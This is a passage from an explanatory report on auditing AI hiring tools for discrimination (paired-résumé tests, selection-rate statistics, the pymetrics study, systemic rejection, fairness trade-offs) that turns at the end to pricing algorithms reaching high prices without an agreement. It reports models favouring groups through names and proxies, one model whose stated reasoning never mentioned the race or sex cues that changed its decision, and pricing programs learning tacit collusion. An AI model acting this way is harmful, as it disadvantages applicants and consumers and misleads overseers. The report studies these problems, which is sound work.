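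Gao and colleagues suggest that developers caused this reversal by changing how they teach models to behave after the initial training on text. Their experiment did not test that explanation. GPT-3.5-turbo is the only 2023 model in the panel, so all of the evidence for the earlier preference comes from it. The reversal would not protect an employer in court, because Title VII covers applicants of every race and both sexes.

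The gap also understates how often a name matters. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, favoured Black names by 3.0 points overall. But it gave the two applicants different answers in 3,643 pairs, or 15% of the total, passing only the Black applicant in about 2,180 and only the white applicant in about 1,460. Some of these differences are probably due to the particular names and not to race, since replacing one white name with another can also change a close decision. Even so, a model with a gap of zero could be rejecting many people because of their names. Small audits can miss such effects. *Bias in the Tails* (2026) examined nearly a million résumé summaries written by language models and found that changing the name mainly affected the evaluation of the candidate in the summary, with rare but consequential effects on later decisions.

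### Résumés without names

*Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues, 2026) tested whether removing names reduces bias. Five models scored 60 résumés in the standard Japanese format from 1 to 10, and a female name raised the score by an average of 0.16 points. Telling the models to disregard the candidate's name and sex made little difference, but deleting the name removed nearly all of the effect. The deletion was bound to do this because the name was the only difference between the versions. It also led GPT-4o to refuse 42% of the requests that had gone through the name filter.

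Real résumés contain clues to a person's background besides the name. Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026), in *Small Changes, Big Impact*, tested 18 models on résumés that had no names but kept these other clues. They started with 100 résumés, each written for a real job advertised in Singapore. They added a short section to each, listing languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies associated with men or women from one of four ethnic groups (Chinese, Malay, Indian or Caucasian). A Chinese man's version might mention Mandarin and a robotics club, while a Malay woman's might mention Malay and traditional dance. They made five versions of each résumé for each of the eight combinations of gender and ethnicity, or 4,000 in total, and all the versions for a given job had the same qualifications.

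The added sections revealed a candidate's background almost completely. Google's Gemini 3 Flash scored about 0.97 out of 1 at identifying ethnicity when given only the line about languages, compared with 0.13 without any of the added lines. Activities and hobbies revealed the candidate's sex.

In one test, a model chose between a résumé with an added section and the same résumé without one. In a second test, it scored each résumé separately from 1 to 100, and the researchers counted how often each group reached the top score for a job. Chinese and Caucasian applicants generally did best in both tests, and Malay and Indian applicants did worst. The gap between the best and worst groups averaged six to seven percentage points. When the models scored résumés separately, men ranked above women in all four ethnic groups, the opposite of what Gao and colleagues found for most models.

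Some of the added details could matter for a job, since a robotics club may indicate technical skill. The researchers therefore repeated the first test on four models with résumés that differed only in the languages listed. The version with Mandarin won most often in all four, beating the least successful version by 0.8 to 13.3 points. None of the jobs required a particular language, but about three quarters of Singapore's residents are Chinese, so an employer might reasonably value Mandarin anyway. The test therefore shows that the models respond to a clue about ethnicity, but not that they respond to ethnicity itself.

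Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, have better evidence on that question. They added one line to résumés without names, listing membership of an alumni network at Howard or Morehouse, which are historically Black, or at Georgetown or Emory, which are mostly white. The models favoured applicants from the Black colleges. To find out whether race was the reason, the researchers used a separate set of texts about Black and white people. They recorded the numbers that a model computes internally while reading each text, and averaged them for each group. The difference between the two averages gives a direction *u*, scaled to length one, that roughly represents race. For any new text with internal values *v*, they replaced *v* with

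*v* − (*v* · *u* − *m*) *u*,

where *m* is the midpoint between the two groups along *u*. Every applicant then has the same neutral value in that direction, and the rest of *v* stays the same. This greatly reduced the preference for the Black colleges, although the direction came from texts that had nothing to do with colleges. The models were therefore probably treating the college as a sign of race, and not just of prestige or location.

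The plaintiffs in *Mobley* make a similar argument about Workday's software. Karvonen and Marks did not test that software, and the models they tested favoured applicants from Morehouse.

### Why audits disagree

Some audits of language models have found preferences for white men, for women or for Black applicants, while others have found no preference. The results differ partly because the audits gave the models different tasks. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) followed the same applicants through three steps of hiring. They turned each of 2,484 résumés into 12 versions, one for a man and one for a woman from each of six ethnic groups, by changing the name, title, pronouns, affiliations and some descriptive phrases. Five models estimated a salary for each version, recommended ten jobs and wrote a short assessment. Each model did all three tasks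 twice, once in the role of an ordinary recruiter and once as a senior expert with fairness training.

The average salary estimate was higher for men in all ten combinations of model and role, by 1.0% to 2.8%. Describing the model as an expert with fairness training did not consistently narrow the gap. The written assessments used warmer terms for women and more assertive ones for men. The lists of recommended jobs for men and women had few titles in common, but the lists differed just as much when the researchers sent GPT-4o-mini the same request twice for a small set of résumés. Without that comparison, an auditor could easily mistake random variation for discrimination.

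Part of the salary gap came from the descriptive phrases, which included words such as "decisive" in the male versions and "empathetic" in the female versions. In a follow-up with 300 résumés and four models, the researchers varied these phrases separately from the name, title and pronouns. The male phrases raised every model's salary estimate in both roles. The male name, title and pronouns raised it by 1.2% to 1.5% for three of the four models in the recruiter role, but for only one in the expert role. Their effect was therefore less consistent than the headline result suggests.

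The same model can favour women on one task and men on another. Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo (2026), in *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, gave seven older models 120 résumés and asked separately whether to hire the candidate and what to pay. Overall, the models were 14% more likely to hire a woman than an otherwise identical man, but most of them recommended slightly lower pay for women. An auditor who asked only about hiring would have reported a bias against men. Most of these models date from 2023, so their preference for hiring women also casts doubt on the idea that models simply switched from favouring men to favouring women around 2024.

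Realistic detail in a prompt can also make instructions against bias ineffective. Karvonen and Marks first tested simple hiring prompts with four instructions against bias, ranging from a reminder of the law to a detailed statement of fairness principles. The racial and gender gaps almost disappeared, as they had in earlier studies. The researchers then added the company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page, as a real employer would, and the same instructions stopped working. With a description of Meta, three leading commercial models favoured Black applicants by 6 to 9 points, and the gap for one smaller model rose from 2 to 11 points. Across all the experiments, gaps reached 12 points, always in favour of Black and female candidates.

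Meta's description included phrases about welcoming people from all backgrounds, which might have encouraged the preference, but deleting them made little difference. The answer format mattered more. The six-to-nine-point gaps appeared when the models answered only yes or no, and disappeared when they had to reason before answering. The gaps returned when the prompt told the models to accept only the top 10% of candidates. The researchers did not establish why any of these changes had its effect, so an employer cannot reliably predict which wording will be safe.

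The models' written reasoning did not reveal the bias either. The researchers examined 63 résumés for which Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision when only the clue to race or sex changed, and its explanations never mentioned race or sex. Tan and colleagues also asked for an explanation before each decision, which reduced the differences between groups in some models and increased them in others.

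Neutralising the internal directions for race and sex worked better than any instruction and reduced the gaps to below 2.5 points in every test. However, it requires access to a model's internal values, which companies that use commercial models over the internet usually don't have. It also lowered the models' scores on a test of general knowledge by 0.1 to 3.7 points.

The wording of a job advertisement can push the results in the other direction. Kitahara and Yamaguchi (2026), in *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs*, asked six small models how well a job suited candidates whose sex or race was stated in the prompt. Advertisements with words such as "competitive" and "decisive" lowered the scores of women. Those advertisements were also more often for sales and management roles, so the wording may not be the only cause. Their experiment on race better isolated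 the effect of wording because it kept the job titles the same. Phrases such as "seamless cultural fit" substantially lowered the scores of candidates who were not white.

The bias a test finds also depends on which clue it gives to a person's group and what form of answer it asks for. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) describes two studies of these effects. In one, covering 14.8 million prompts, different clues to the same group changed the models' answers in only partly overlapping ways, so the size and even the direction of a bias depended on the clue. The other, by Vohra and Ravikiran, varied only the names on applications for jobs, loans and medical care. None of its 36 planned comparisons showed a significant difference after correction for multiple testing. Whether the models rated or ranked the applicants affected the results about as much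 as the applicants' apparent identity did.

An audit result therefore applies to one combination of model, prompt, job and task. An employer needs a new audit after switching to a newer model, rewriting the job description or starting to use a screening tool to suggest salaries.

### From paired résumés to real applicants

A paired test shows that the clue to an applicant's group, such as a name, caused the difference in that setting, which a comparison of real applicants can rarely show. But real applicants differ in more than their names, so the test doesn't show how many people from each group will pass the screening.

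Suppose a language model has the college preference from the opening hiring case, which led to pass rates of 31% for white applicants and 19% for Black applicants. Suppose it also passes Black applicants one percentage point more often because of their names. A paired test of names would show a bias in favour of Black applicants, but the actual pass rates would be 31% for white applicants and 20% for Black applicants, an impact ratio of 0.65.

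The effect on applicants also depends on how people use the model's answers. Kitahara and Yamaguchi cite an experiment in which 528 people screened résumés with help from a simulated AI system that had racial preferences. They followed its recommendations up to 90% of the time. The effect also depends on how many employers use similar models. *Monocultural Biases* (2026) argues that biases shared by several models can exclude the same groups from many jobs at once.

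### Preferences that form during use

In the tests above, a model judges each application or pair without a record of its previous decisions. A system that keeps such a record and learns how its choices turned out can develop new preferences. *Large Language Models Develop Novel Social Biases Through Adaptive Exploration* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) demonstrated this with a hiring game from psychology. Over 40 rounds, a model assigned candidates from invented demographic groups to different kinds of job and learned whether they succeeded. Every candidate had a 90% chance of success in every job.

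The models couldn't have learned stereotypes about the groups from their training data, because the groups were invented. They still began to reserve certain jobs for certain groups, more strongly than people who played the same game. Newer and larger models did this more than older ones, even though they do better on standard bias tests that ask for a single answer.

The models did this because they explored too little. For example, a manager might hire one person from each of two groups, then always hire from the group with the higher success rate so far. If each person has a 90% chance of success, the chance that exactly one of the first two fails is 2 × 0.9 × 0.1, or 18%. The manager would then never hire from that person's group again, because its success rate would be zero and the other group's rate, which includes at least one success, would always be higher. The manager would never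 find out that the two groups are equally good. After 40 hires, the record might show 35 successes out of 39 for one group and none out of one for the other, which would seem to justify the manager's decision.

Language models' behaviour in the game fits this explanation, although they do not follow this exact rule. When Wu and colleagues lowered the chance of success to 10%, the models tried more groups and generally treated them more equally. A high success rate has the opposite effect because almost any first choice seems to work, so there is little reason to try another. *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads* (2026) found the same weakness in tasks where a model chooses repeatedly between options with unknown payoffs. Small early differences led to stable preferences that later evidence did little to change.

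The preferences also made the models worse at finding good candidates. In another version of the game, each of four groups really was best at one kind of job. After 40 rounds, two models identified the best group for a job only 26% of the time, barely better than the 25% expected from guessing, and they did no better after 80 rounds.

General appeals to fairness only sometimes reduced the bias. Including diversity in the model's goal, so that it had an incentive to spread jobs across groups, worked much better. This made most models' assignments more even than random ones, although Google's Gemini remained biased. If groups differ in how often they succeed, for example because of education, such an incentive can reduce the total number of successes. Relevant information about individual candidates also helped. In a version of the game about resettling refugees, adding age and education reduced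 sorting by ethnic group more than adding hair colour and tattoos did. Since a résumé contains far more relevant information than the game's group labels, the bias may be weaker in real hiring. A tool that judges each résumé separately and keeps no history can't develop the bias in this way.

A paired test before release would not find such a preference, because the preference depends on the record of past hires that the system gives the model, and that record is empty before the first hire. An auditor can still test for the general tendency by simulating many rounds of hiring, as Wu and colleagues did. The group that loses out depends on which early candidates happen to fail, so it can change from one simulation to the next. The auditor would therefore need to measure inequality within each simulation, since every group might do equally well on average across them. The simulations could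 not predict which group a particular employer's system would come to avoid, so the auditor would have to examine that system's decisions and stored history after it had been making real choices.

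## Comparing selection rates: the standard discrimination audit

Paired tests can't show how many people from each group a system rejects in practice, so auditors also compare selection rates among real applicants. The auditor needs to know each applicant's group and whether they passed, but doesn't have to see the model or send it any inputs.

### The four-fifths rule and the significance test

The first step is to calculate the impact ratio, which is a group's selection rate divided by that of the most-selected group. If a tool passes 60% of white applicants and 45% of Black applicants, the impact ratio for Black applicants is 0.45 / 0.60, or 0.75. Under the Uniform Guidelines (Code of Federal Regulations, 2024), US agencies generally treat a ratio below four-fifths as evidence of adverse impact, their term for a measured disparity. A smaller difference can also count if it is statistically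 and practically significant, or if the employer has discouraged one group from applying. A larger difference may not count if it is based on small numbers.

The exception for small numbers is necessary because the ratio does not account for chance. If four of five white applicants and three of five Black applicants pass, the ratio is 0.75, but one different decision would have made the groups equal.

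Auditors therefore add a significance test, usually the two-sample z-test. Let *s*₁ be the selection rate of the most-selected group and *s*₂ that of the group of interest, with *n*₁ and *n*₂ applicants. Let *p* be the selection rate of the two groups pooled together. Then

*z* = (*s*₁ − *s*₂) / √(*p*(1 − *p*)(1/*n*₁ + 1/*n*₂)).

The bottom of the fraction is the typical gap that chance would produce if both groups had the same probability of passing. In that case, *z* would be above 1.96 or below −1.96 only about 5% of the time.

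Suppose the rates of 60% and 45% come from 400 white applicants and 40 Black applicants. The ratio is below 0.8, but *z* is only about 1.8, so an auditor who requires both a low ratio and a statistically significant difference flags nothing. With 800 and 80 applicants and the same rates, *z* is about 2.6 and the auditor flags the job. If 60% and 45% are the tool's long-run rates, the smaller audit will flag the disparity a little less than half the time, and the larger one about 70% of the time. Data on more applicants solves this problem, but an employer that hires a few people a year may never have enough.

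Very large samples have the opposite problem. With 400,000 white applicants and 40,000 Black applicants, selection rates of 60% and 59% give a *z* of 3.9 and a ratio of 0.98. The difference is almost certainly real but may be too small to matter, which is a reason to require both a low ratio and a high *z*. OFCCP, the Labor Department office that oversees federal contractors, describes such a policy. It generally would not pursue a ratio below 0.8 unless the disparity was also statistically and practically significant. It applied the z-test to pools of 30 or more people, with a cutoff of 2.0.

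*AgentFairBench* (2026) tests whether language models discriminate when they act as agents. In one of its 34 comparisons, a Claude Sonnet model selected 50.0% of applicants with names typical of white men and 64.6% of those with names typical of Black women, a ratio of 0.77. A separate randomisation test also found a difference. But the applicants came from only 24 invented profiles, so the paper treats this low ratio as a screening statistic, not as a finding about any deployed system.

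The EEOC projected in its agenda that its withdrawal of the Uniform Guidelines would become final in November 2026 and take effect in January 2027, according to the National Law Review. The EEOC says in its summary that the withdrawal would not affect how other agencies use the guidelines. Title VII sets no numerical threshold, so plaintiffs could still offer the same calculations as evidence of a disparity.

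### Pooling different jobs

An audit can pass a discriminatory tool if it combines jobs. Suppose an employer uses a tool for two jobs, with these results:

| | White applicants selected | Black applicants selected | Black rate ÷ white rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job A | 600 of 1,000 (60%) | 40 of 100 (40%) | 0.67 |
| Job B | 700 of 1,000 (70%) | 700 of 1,000 (70%) | 1.00 |
| Both jobs | 1,300 of 2,000 (65%) | 740 of 1,100 (67%) | 1.03 |

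The tool fails both parts of the standard for job A, with a *z* of about 3.9. In the combined data, Black applicants are selected at a slightly higher rate than white applicants, so the tool passes the audit. This happens because 91% of the Black applicants applied for job B, where the tool selects a larger share of applicants. Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox.

Pooling can also create a disparity that doesn't exist in any job. Suppose the selection rate is 30% for every group in job A and 70% for every group in job B. If 80% of Black applicants and 20% of white applicants apply for job A, and the rest apply for job B, the combined selection rates are 38% for Black applicants and 62% for white applicants, a ratio of 0.61. More applicants wouldn't help in either example, because the ratio would stay the same. The auditor needs to know which job each person applied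 for.

Separating the jobs makes each sample smaller, so differences due to chance are again a problem. An auditor can detect a small gap that recurs across many jobs by comparing the groups within each job and then adding up the differences, as the Mantel–Haenszel test does. But a gap in favour of a group in one job can still cancel a gap against it in another, so the auditor also has to look at the individual jobs.

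### Four million applications to one vendor's clients

The largest study of these problems in real hiring, published by Bommasani and colleagues in May 2026, uses data from pymetrics, the vendor that scores applicants on online games. The data cover 4,197,168 applications from about 3.4 million people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022. A pymetrics model scored each application, and the researchers counted a score of at least 0.5 as a recommendation. The models recommended 58.2% of applicants for the average position. Positions drew about 2,400 applications on average, so a recruiter was unlikely to look at applicants the model had not recommended.

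When the researchers pooled all the positions, the models recommended 58.3% of white applicants, 56.8% of Hispanic applicants, 53.3% of Asian applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants. The lowest impact ratio was 0.90. This agrees with earlier research by pymetrics staff, who also reported pooled results and found nothing that would prompt scrutiny under US law.

The researchers then tested each position separately, using only applicants who had reported their race and only positions with at least 30 such applicants. They could make the comparison for Black applicants at 772 positions. At 136 of these (17.6%), the impact ratio was below 0.8 and *z* was at least 1.96. Because hundreds of tests will produce some false alarms, the researchers applied the Benjamini–Hochberg correction. It ranks the results from the least to the most likely to arise by chance and sets a stricter cutoff, chosen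 so that on average no more than 5% of the flagged results should be false. After the correction, 82 positions (10.6%) remained, of which about four would be false alarms at the 5% limit.

| Group | Positions tested | Flagged before correction | Flagged after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 772 | 136 (17.6%) | 82 (10.6%) |
| Asian | 883 | 75 (8.5%) | 47 (5.3%) |
| Hispanic | 748 | 46 (6.1%) | 6 (0.8%) |
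| White | 877 | 17 (1.9%) | 4 (0.5%) |

The z-test flags positions somewhat too readily here, because the reference group is whichever group happened to do best. That probably doesn't explain the result for Black applicants, since Hispanic applicants submitted a similar number of applications and the same procedure flagged only six positions for them. The uncorrected figure is also useful, because an agency investigating a single position would have no reason to correct for the hundreds of others in the study.

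The 82 positions received 25.9% of all applications from Black applicants, and 30.7% of Black applicants applied to at least one of them. These positions averaged about 490 applications from Black applicants, roughly three times as many as the other tested positions. The difference may be partly statistical, because a gap in selection rates of a given size is easier to detect in a larger sample. If Black and Asian applicants to the flagged positions had been recommended at the rate of the most-selected group, another 11,513 applications from Black applicants and 29,320 from Asian applicants would have gone forward.

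Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* (2026), a summary by the researchers, explains the contrast with the pooled result using a hypothetical tool that often recommends Black applicants for warehouse jobs and rarely for finance jobs. The pymetrics data needn't contain such opposite preferences, because an auditor would also expect a pooled ratio of 0.90 if many positions had small gaps and some had large ones. Combining similar jobs hid the problem too. When the researchers grouped positions by occupation, only architecture and engineering had a ratio below 0.8, at 0.65 for Black applicants and 0.79 for Asian applicants.

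In an interview (Smith, 2026, *Q&A*), Sarah Bana, one of the researchers, guessed that the disparities arise because behaviour in the games acts as a proxy for race. She gave the example of a game that measures risk-taking by having people inflate balloons. Someone living in poverty may have good reason to be more cautious. But Bana said the study has no causal evidence. The study also did not compare pymetrics with how the same employers would have chosen without it, so it does not support Stanford HAI's statement that these tools "increase racial bias".

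Selection for a flagged position may also be lawful. The researchers could not measure how well applicants would have done the work, which an employer would need to show in its defence. Some clients used different cutoffs from the one in the analysis. Only 16% of applicants reported living in the United States, and more than half gave no country, so some of the positions were probably outside US law.

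Harver, which now owns pymetrics, did not respond to Lichtenberg's request for comment (*Largest study of AI hiring algorithms to date finds ‘clear racial disparities’*, 2026). pymetrics' *Understanding Your Assessment* summarises a more recent audit, carried out for New York City's audit law, of applicants from 2024. The tool selected 59.0% of Black applicants and 57.1% of white applicants, and the auditor gave it a pass. The models may have improved since 2022, or Black applicants may have applied more often to positions with high selection rates. The published figures combine all the positions, so we can't tell from them which explanation is right.

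### Rejection by every employer

Suppose 100 people each apply to three employers, and each employer's software rejects 40 of them. If the three decisions are independent, all three employers will reject about six of the same people, since 0.4³ is 6.4%. If the employers use the same model, all three will reject the same 40. In either case, an audit of any one employer would find 60 people selected and 40 rejected, and the impact ratio could be 1.00 for every group.

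This is systemic rejection, and algorithmic monoculture makes it more likely. Bommasani and colleagues could measure it because pymetrics kept each applicant's identifier the same across employers. Of the people who applied to four positions, 10% received no recommendation. Only about 3% would have received none if each position had independently rejected 41.8% of applicants, the overall average. Of those who applied to ten positions, 4% received no recommendation, compared with about 0.02% on the same assumption. The researchers used a more precise comparison that allowed for each position's own rejection rate, and the observed rate was higher than expected for every number of applications. The figure for ten applications comes from only 522 people, about 21 of whom received no recommendation, while the figure for four comes from 35,712.

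The models had much in common. Twelve of the games were the same for every position, and pymetrics reused an applicant's results for 330 days. In 42 cases, employers shared a model, so an applicant to two of them would get the same score twice. But few people in the data applied to two employers with a shared model, so most of the agreement must have come from different models that gave high scores to similar behaviour in the games.

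Another possible explanation is that people who get a job stop applying. Those with ten applications would then include many who had already failed repeatedly, even if every decision was independent. A simulation in the study avoids this problem. The researchers picked 1,000 applicants at random, asked pymetrics to score them with 495 models, and got results for 939. Everyone passed at least 52 of the models. For each person, the researchers then kept only the models whose applicants overlapped with those of the models the person had faced. This left about 145 models per person on average, from which they drew at random. It took 25 draws to bring the share of people rejected by every model drawn below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the models had been independent.

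The simulation is good evidence that pymetrics' models agree with one another more than chance would produce. That agreement could be justified, since independent employers who judged applicants accurately would also tend to reject the same weak ones. To address this, the researchers turned to the economists' experiment with 83,000 fictitious applications, where the rate of rejection by every company was close to what independent decisions would produce. But the economists had designed those applications to be equally appealing, while real applicants differ in quality, which could itself make employers agree. The comparison therefore can't show that a shared vendor caused the extra rejections.

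To detect systemic rejection, an auditor needs records that track the same person across employers, and usually only the vendor has them. A single employer could not detect it even with more applicants. Bommasani and colleagues suggest that agencies use their investigative powers to obtain such data. Even then, discrimination law might offer no remedy, because the people rejected by every employer may not share a protected trait.

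### Agreement between language models

Employers that buy from different vendors can still make similar decisions if the vendors build on similar language models. *Monocultural Biases* tested ten open models from ten developers, including Google, Nvidia and Alibaba. The researchers created 760 hiring decisions across 76 occupations. In each decision, a model chose which of two candidates to call back. The researchers varied one candidate's name and graduation year to suggest race, sex and age. Each model made every choice 20 times, ten times with the candidates in each order.

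The researchers counted a candidate as excluded if at least nine of the ten models chose that person less than half the time. If each model had been equally likely to favour either candidate, independently of the others, about 1% of candidates would have been excluded. The actual rate was 5.6% for the models' base versions, which had only learned to predict text, and 17.3% for the versions further trained to follow instructions and act as assistants.

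Most of this increase appears to come from agreement about qualifications. The later training increased the effect of job titles, degrees and skills on the models' decisions. With the effects of race, sex and age averaged out, the correlation between two models' decisions rose by 0.38 on average, while the correlation between their demographic biases rose by only 0.09. An applicant whom several models reject may therefore simply be the weaker of the two.

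But qualifications can't explain the differences between demographic groups, because the researchers kept them the same for every group. The exclusion rate for the assistant versions ranged from 12.2% to 21.7% across combinations of race, sex and age. It averaged 20.1% for candidates aged 45 to 58 and 14.5% for those aged 22 to 35. Eight of the ten models became less favourable to older candidates after the later training, while the changes for race and sex came largely from a few models. The 2025 audit of pymetrics examined only race and sex, so it could not have found an age disparity.

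These percentages don't predict exclusion in a real labour market, because one of the two candidates always had to lose, the profiles were short, and the models were small enough to run on a single graphics processor. The important finding for auditors is that many models share a preference. An employer might tolerate a slight preference for younger applicants in its own tool without knowing that other companies' tools share it. The researchers propose that regulators require standard tests so they can compare results across firms.

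### Combinations of race and sex

Suppose 100 white men, 100 white women, 100 Black men and 100 Black women apply, and a tool selects 40% of the Black women and 60% of each other group. The selection rate is 50% for all Black applicants and 60% for white applicants, so the impact ratio is 0.83. The ratio for women is also 0.83, so the tool passes on both race and sex. The ratio for Black women is 0.67, but an auditor will find this only by calculating it separately.

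Bommasani and colleagues also compared groups defined by both race and sex. They found adverse impact against Black women at 56 positions, which received 43.8% of applications from Black women. For Black men, the figures were 71 positions and 35.4%. Both percentages are higher than the 25.9% for Black applicants as a whole. Dividing each race by sex creates more groups, which tends to raise the highest selection rate and so lower every other group's ratio to it. Overall selection rates were similar for Black women (53.0%) and Black men (52.0%), so the gap between 43.8% and 35.4% doesn't mean the models treated Black women much worse than Black men.

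The samples also shrink. The number of positions where the researchers could make the comparison fell from 772 for all Black applicants to about 660 for Black women. Small groups can make the results unstable. In the 2025 audit of pymetrics, the most-selected group by race and sex was American Indian or Alaska Native women, at 64.5%, but they numbered only 138 of more than 140,000 people. The auditor calculated no ratios for groups this small and used Black men, at 58.1%, as the reference. With the 138 women as the reference, the ratio for men of two or more races would have been 0.78, below the legal threshold. This is the widest gap among 91 possible pairs of groups, so chance could well have produced it.

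More applicants would eventually settle such cases, but each added trait multiplies the number of groups. Seven racial categories and two sexes make 14 groups, and adding three age bands makes 42. An auditor studying a single job will have too few applicants to test every combination.

### Missing and inferred data

Only 40.2% of the applicants in the pymetrics study reported their race, because some employers did not allow the vendor to ask and some applicants chose not to answer. The 2025 audit includes 283,256 people in its figures for sex but only 157,198 in its figures for race, so it also lacks race data for at least 44% of the people it counted by sex.

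Missing answers about race do little harm if the people who answer are like those who don't. Otherwise they can hide a disparity. Suppose a tool selects 600 of 1,000 white applicants and 400 of 1,000 Black applicants, a ratio of 0.67. Half of the white applicants report their race, both among those selected and among those rejected. Among Black applicants, 60% of those selected report it, but only 30% of those rejected. The auditor therefore sees 240 Black applicants selected and 180 rejected, a selection rate of 57%. The white rate is still 60%, so the auditor calculates a ratio of 0.95.

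This can happen even if applicants don't know their results. The games measure traits, such as trust and willingness to take risks, that may also affect whether someone answers a question about race. Different patterns of missing answers could exaggerate a disparity instead. Bommasani and colleagues expect that their study understates the total amount of adverse impact, because it leaves out affected applicants who did not report their race and positions with too few reports to test. That is reasonable for the number of people and positions affected, but the reported percentage of positions with adverse impact could be too high or too low.

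Doubling the number of applicants would not fix this if the same kinds of people still declined to answer. The auditor would need answers from those who declined, or at least from a random sample of them. An employer could also collect the information separately for every applicant and keep it from recruiters and the model.

When applicants don't report their race, an auditor can estimate it from surnames and postcodes, as Meta does for its advertisements. The criteria for the 2025 audit allow inferred data if the company describes and justifies its method. But errors in the estimates usually make the groups' selection rates look more similar. Suppose there are equal numbers of white and Black applicants, a tool selects 60% of the white applicants and 40% of the Black applicants, and the estimate is wrong for a quarter of each group, regardless of who is selected. The people labelled white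 then have a selection rate of 0.75 × 60% + 0.25 × 40%, or 55%, and those labelled Black have a rate of 45%. The ratio of the lower rate to the higher rises from 0.67 to 0.82, so the tool passes the audit.

A larger sample would only make the auditor more confident in the wrong ratio. But an auditor who knows how often the estimates are wrong can correct for the errors. In this example, the errors halve the gap, so the true gap is twice the measured one. To find the error rate, the auditor needs a sample of people whose race they know. The correction is harder if the estimates are less accurate for those who fail, for example because mistakes are more common in certain neighbourhoods.

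### Fairness measures that conflict

Selection rates are only one basis for comparing groups. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) lists several others and notes that researchers have studied conflicts between them. Equality of opportunity requires a tool to pass the same share of each group's qualified applicants. Equalised odds also requires it to pass the same share of each group's unqualified applicants. An employer might instead want equal precision, meaning that the share of selected applicants who are qualified is the same for every group.

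These goals can't all hold when groups differ in their base rate, which here means the share of applicants who are qualified. Let *b* be the base rate, *t* the share of qualified applicants who pass, *u* the share of unqualified applicants who pass, and *q* the precision. The qualified people who pass make up *bt* of all applicants, and the unqualified people who pass make up (1 − *b*)*u*, so

*q* = *bt* / (*bt* + (1 − *b*)*u*).

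Rearranging this gives

*u* = *t* × *b* / (1 − *b*) × (1 − *q*) / *q*.

The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova used this relationship to prove the conflict in 2017. If two groups have the same *t* and *q* but different *b*, they must have different *u*, unless the tool passes no qualified people or no unqualified people.

Suppose 1,000 people apply from each of two groups. In the first group, 500 are qualified, and the tool passes 400 of them (80%) and 100 of the 500 unqualified applicants. In the second group, 300 are qualified, and the tool passes 240 of them (also 80%). The table shows three ways the tool could treat the second group's 700 unqualified applicants.

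| What the tool equalises | Unqualified applicants passed in the second group | Precision, first and second group | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | 60 of 700 (9%) | 80% and 80% | 0.60 |
| Chance of passing for unqualified applicants | 140 of 700 (20%) | 80% and 63% | 0.76 |
| Selection rate | 260 of 700 (37%) | 80% and 48% | 1.00 |

In the first row, an unqualified applicant from the first group is more than twice as likely to pass as one from the second. Only the last row satisfies the four-fifths rule, and there fewer than half of the people selected from the second group are qualified. A tool that made no mistakes would satisfy equality of opportunity, equalised odds and equal precision, but its impact ratio would still be 0.60, as in the electrician's licence example.

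More data cannot remove this conflict, although better data can show whether the base rates really differ. In hiring, an apparent difference may reflect only biased ratings. An auditor who reports only that a tool is "fair" does not say which measure of fairness they used, and a vendor that chooses the measure after seeing the results can often find one its tool passes.

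## How pricing algorithms reach high prices without an agreement

The two subscription programs in the opening example ended up charging $55 when the competitive price was $40. Researchers study how programs could reach such a result by letting them set prices against each other in simulated markets. They choose the costs and demand, so they can calculate the competitive price exactly instead of estimating it.

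### The test market and the collusion index

Much of this research uses a market that Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues set up in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020). Two firms sell similar products that cost 1 per unit to supply. In each round, both firms set their prices at the same time. If they charge *p*₁ and *p*₂, the first firm sells

*q*₁ = exp((2 − *p*₁)/0.25) / [exp((2 − *p*₁)/0.25) + exp((2 − *p*₂)/0.25) + 1]

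and earns (*p*₁ − 1)*q*₁. The 2 is the quality of the product. The 0.25 sets how sensitive customers are to price, and a smaller number would make them switch more readily. The 1 at the end stands for the option of buying from neither firm. Swapping the two prices gives the second firm's sales. Economists call this logit demand.

The competitive price in this market is about 1.47, and a single owner of both firms would charge about 1.92. The collusion index shows where the firms' average profit lies between these two cases:

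index = (actual profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit).

| Price both firms charge | Sales per firm | Profit per firm | Collusion index |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.47 (competitive) | 0.471 | 0.223 | 0 |
| 1.70 | 0.435 | 0.304 | 0.71 |
| 1.92 (monopoly) | 0.365 | 0.337 | 1 |
| 2.50 | 0.107 | 0.160 | −0.55 |

At a price of 1.70, for example, the index is (0.304 − 0.223) / (0.337 − 0.223), or about 0.71. The index can be low even when prices are high, as in the last row. At 2.50, the firms lose so many customers that they earn less than they would by competing, even though the remaining customers pay more than a monopolist would charge. Some researchers calculate the index from prices instead of profits. A price of 1.70 then scores only 0.50, so results from the two versions are not comparable.

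### Learned reward and punishment

If both firms charge 1.70, either one can cut its price to 1.57 and raise its profit for that round from 0.304 to 0.321, while its rival's profit falls to 0.235. But if the cut leads to even one round at the competitive price, the firm that made it earns 0.081 less in that round than it would have at 1.70, which is more than four times what it gained. Two programs can therefore keep the price at 1.70 if each has learned to lower its own price when the other does.

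Calvano and colleagues tested whether programs could learn this by trial and error. They used Q-learning, a simple method in which a program keeps a table of estimates. Each program could choose from 15 prices and remembered both firms' prices from the previous round. Its table had a row for each of the 225 possible pairs of previous prices and a column for each price it could charge next. Each of the 3,375 entries was an estimate of the total profit the program would earn from then on if it charged that price after that pair, with each round's profit counting 5% less than the previous round's.

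After every round, the program updates the entry for the price it has just charged:

new estimate = 0.85 × old estimate + 0.15 × (profit this round + 0.95 × best estimate for the next situation).

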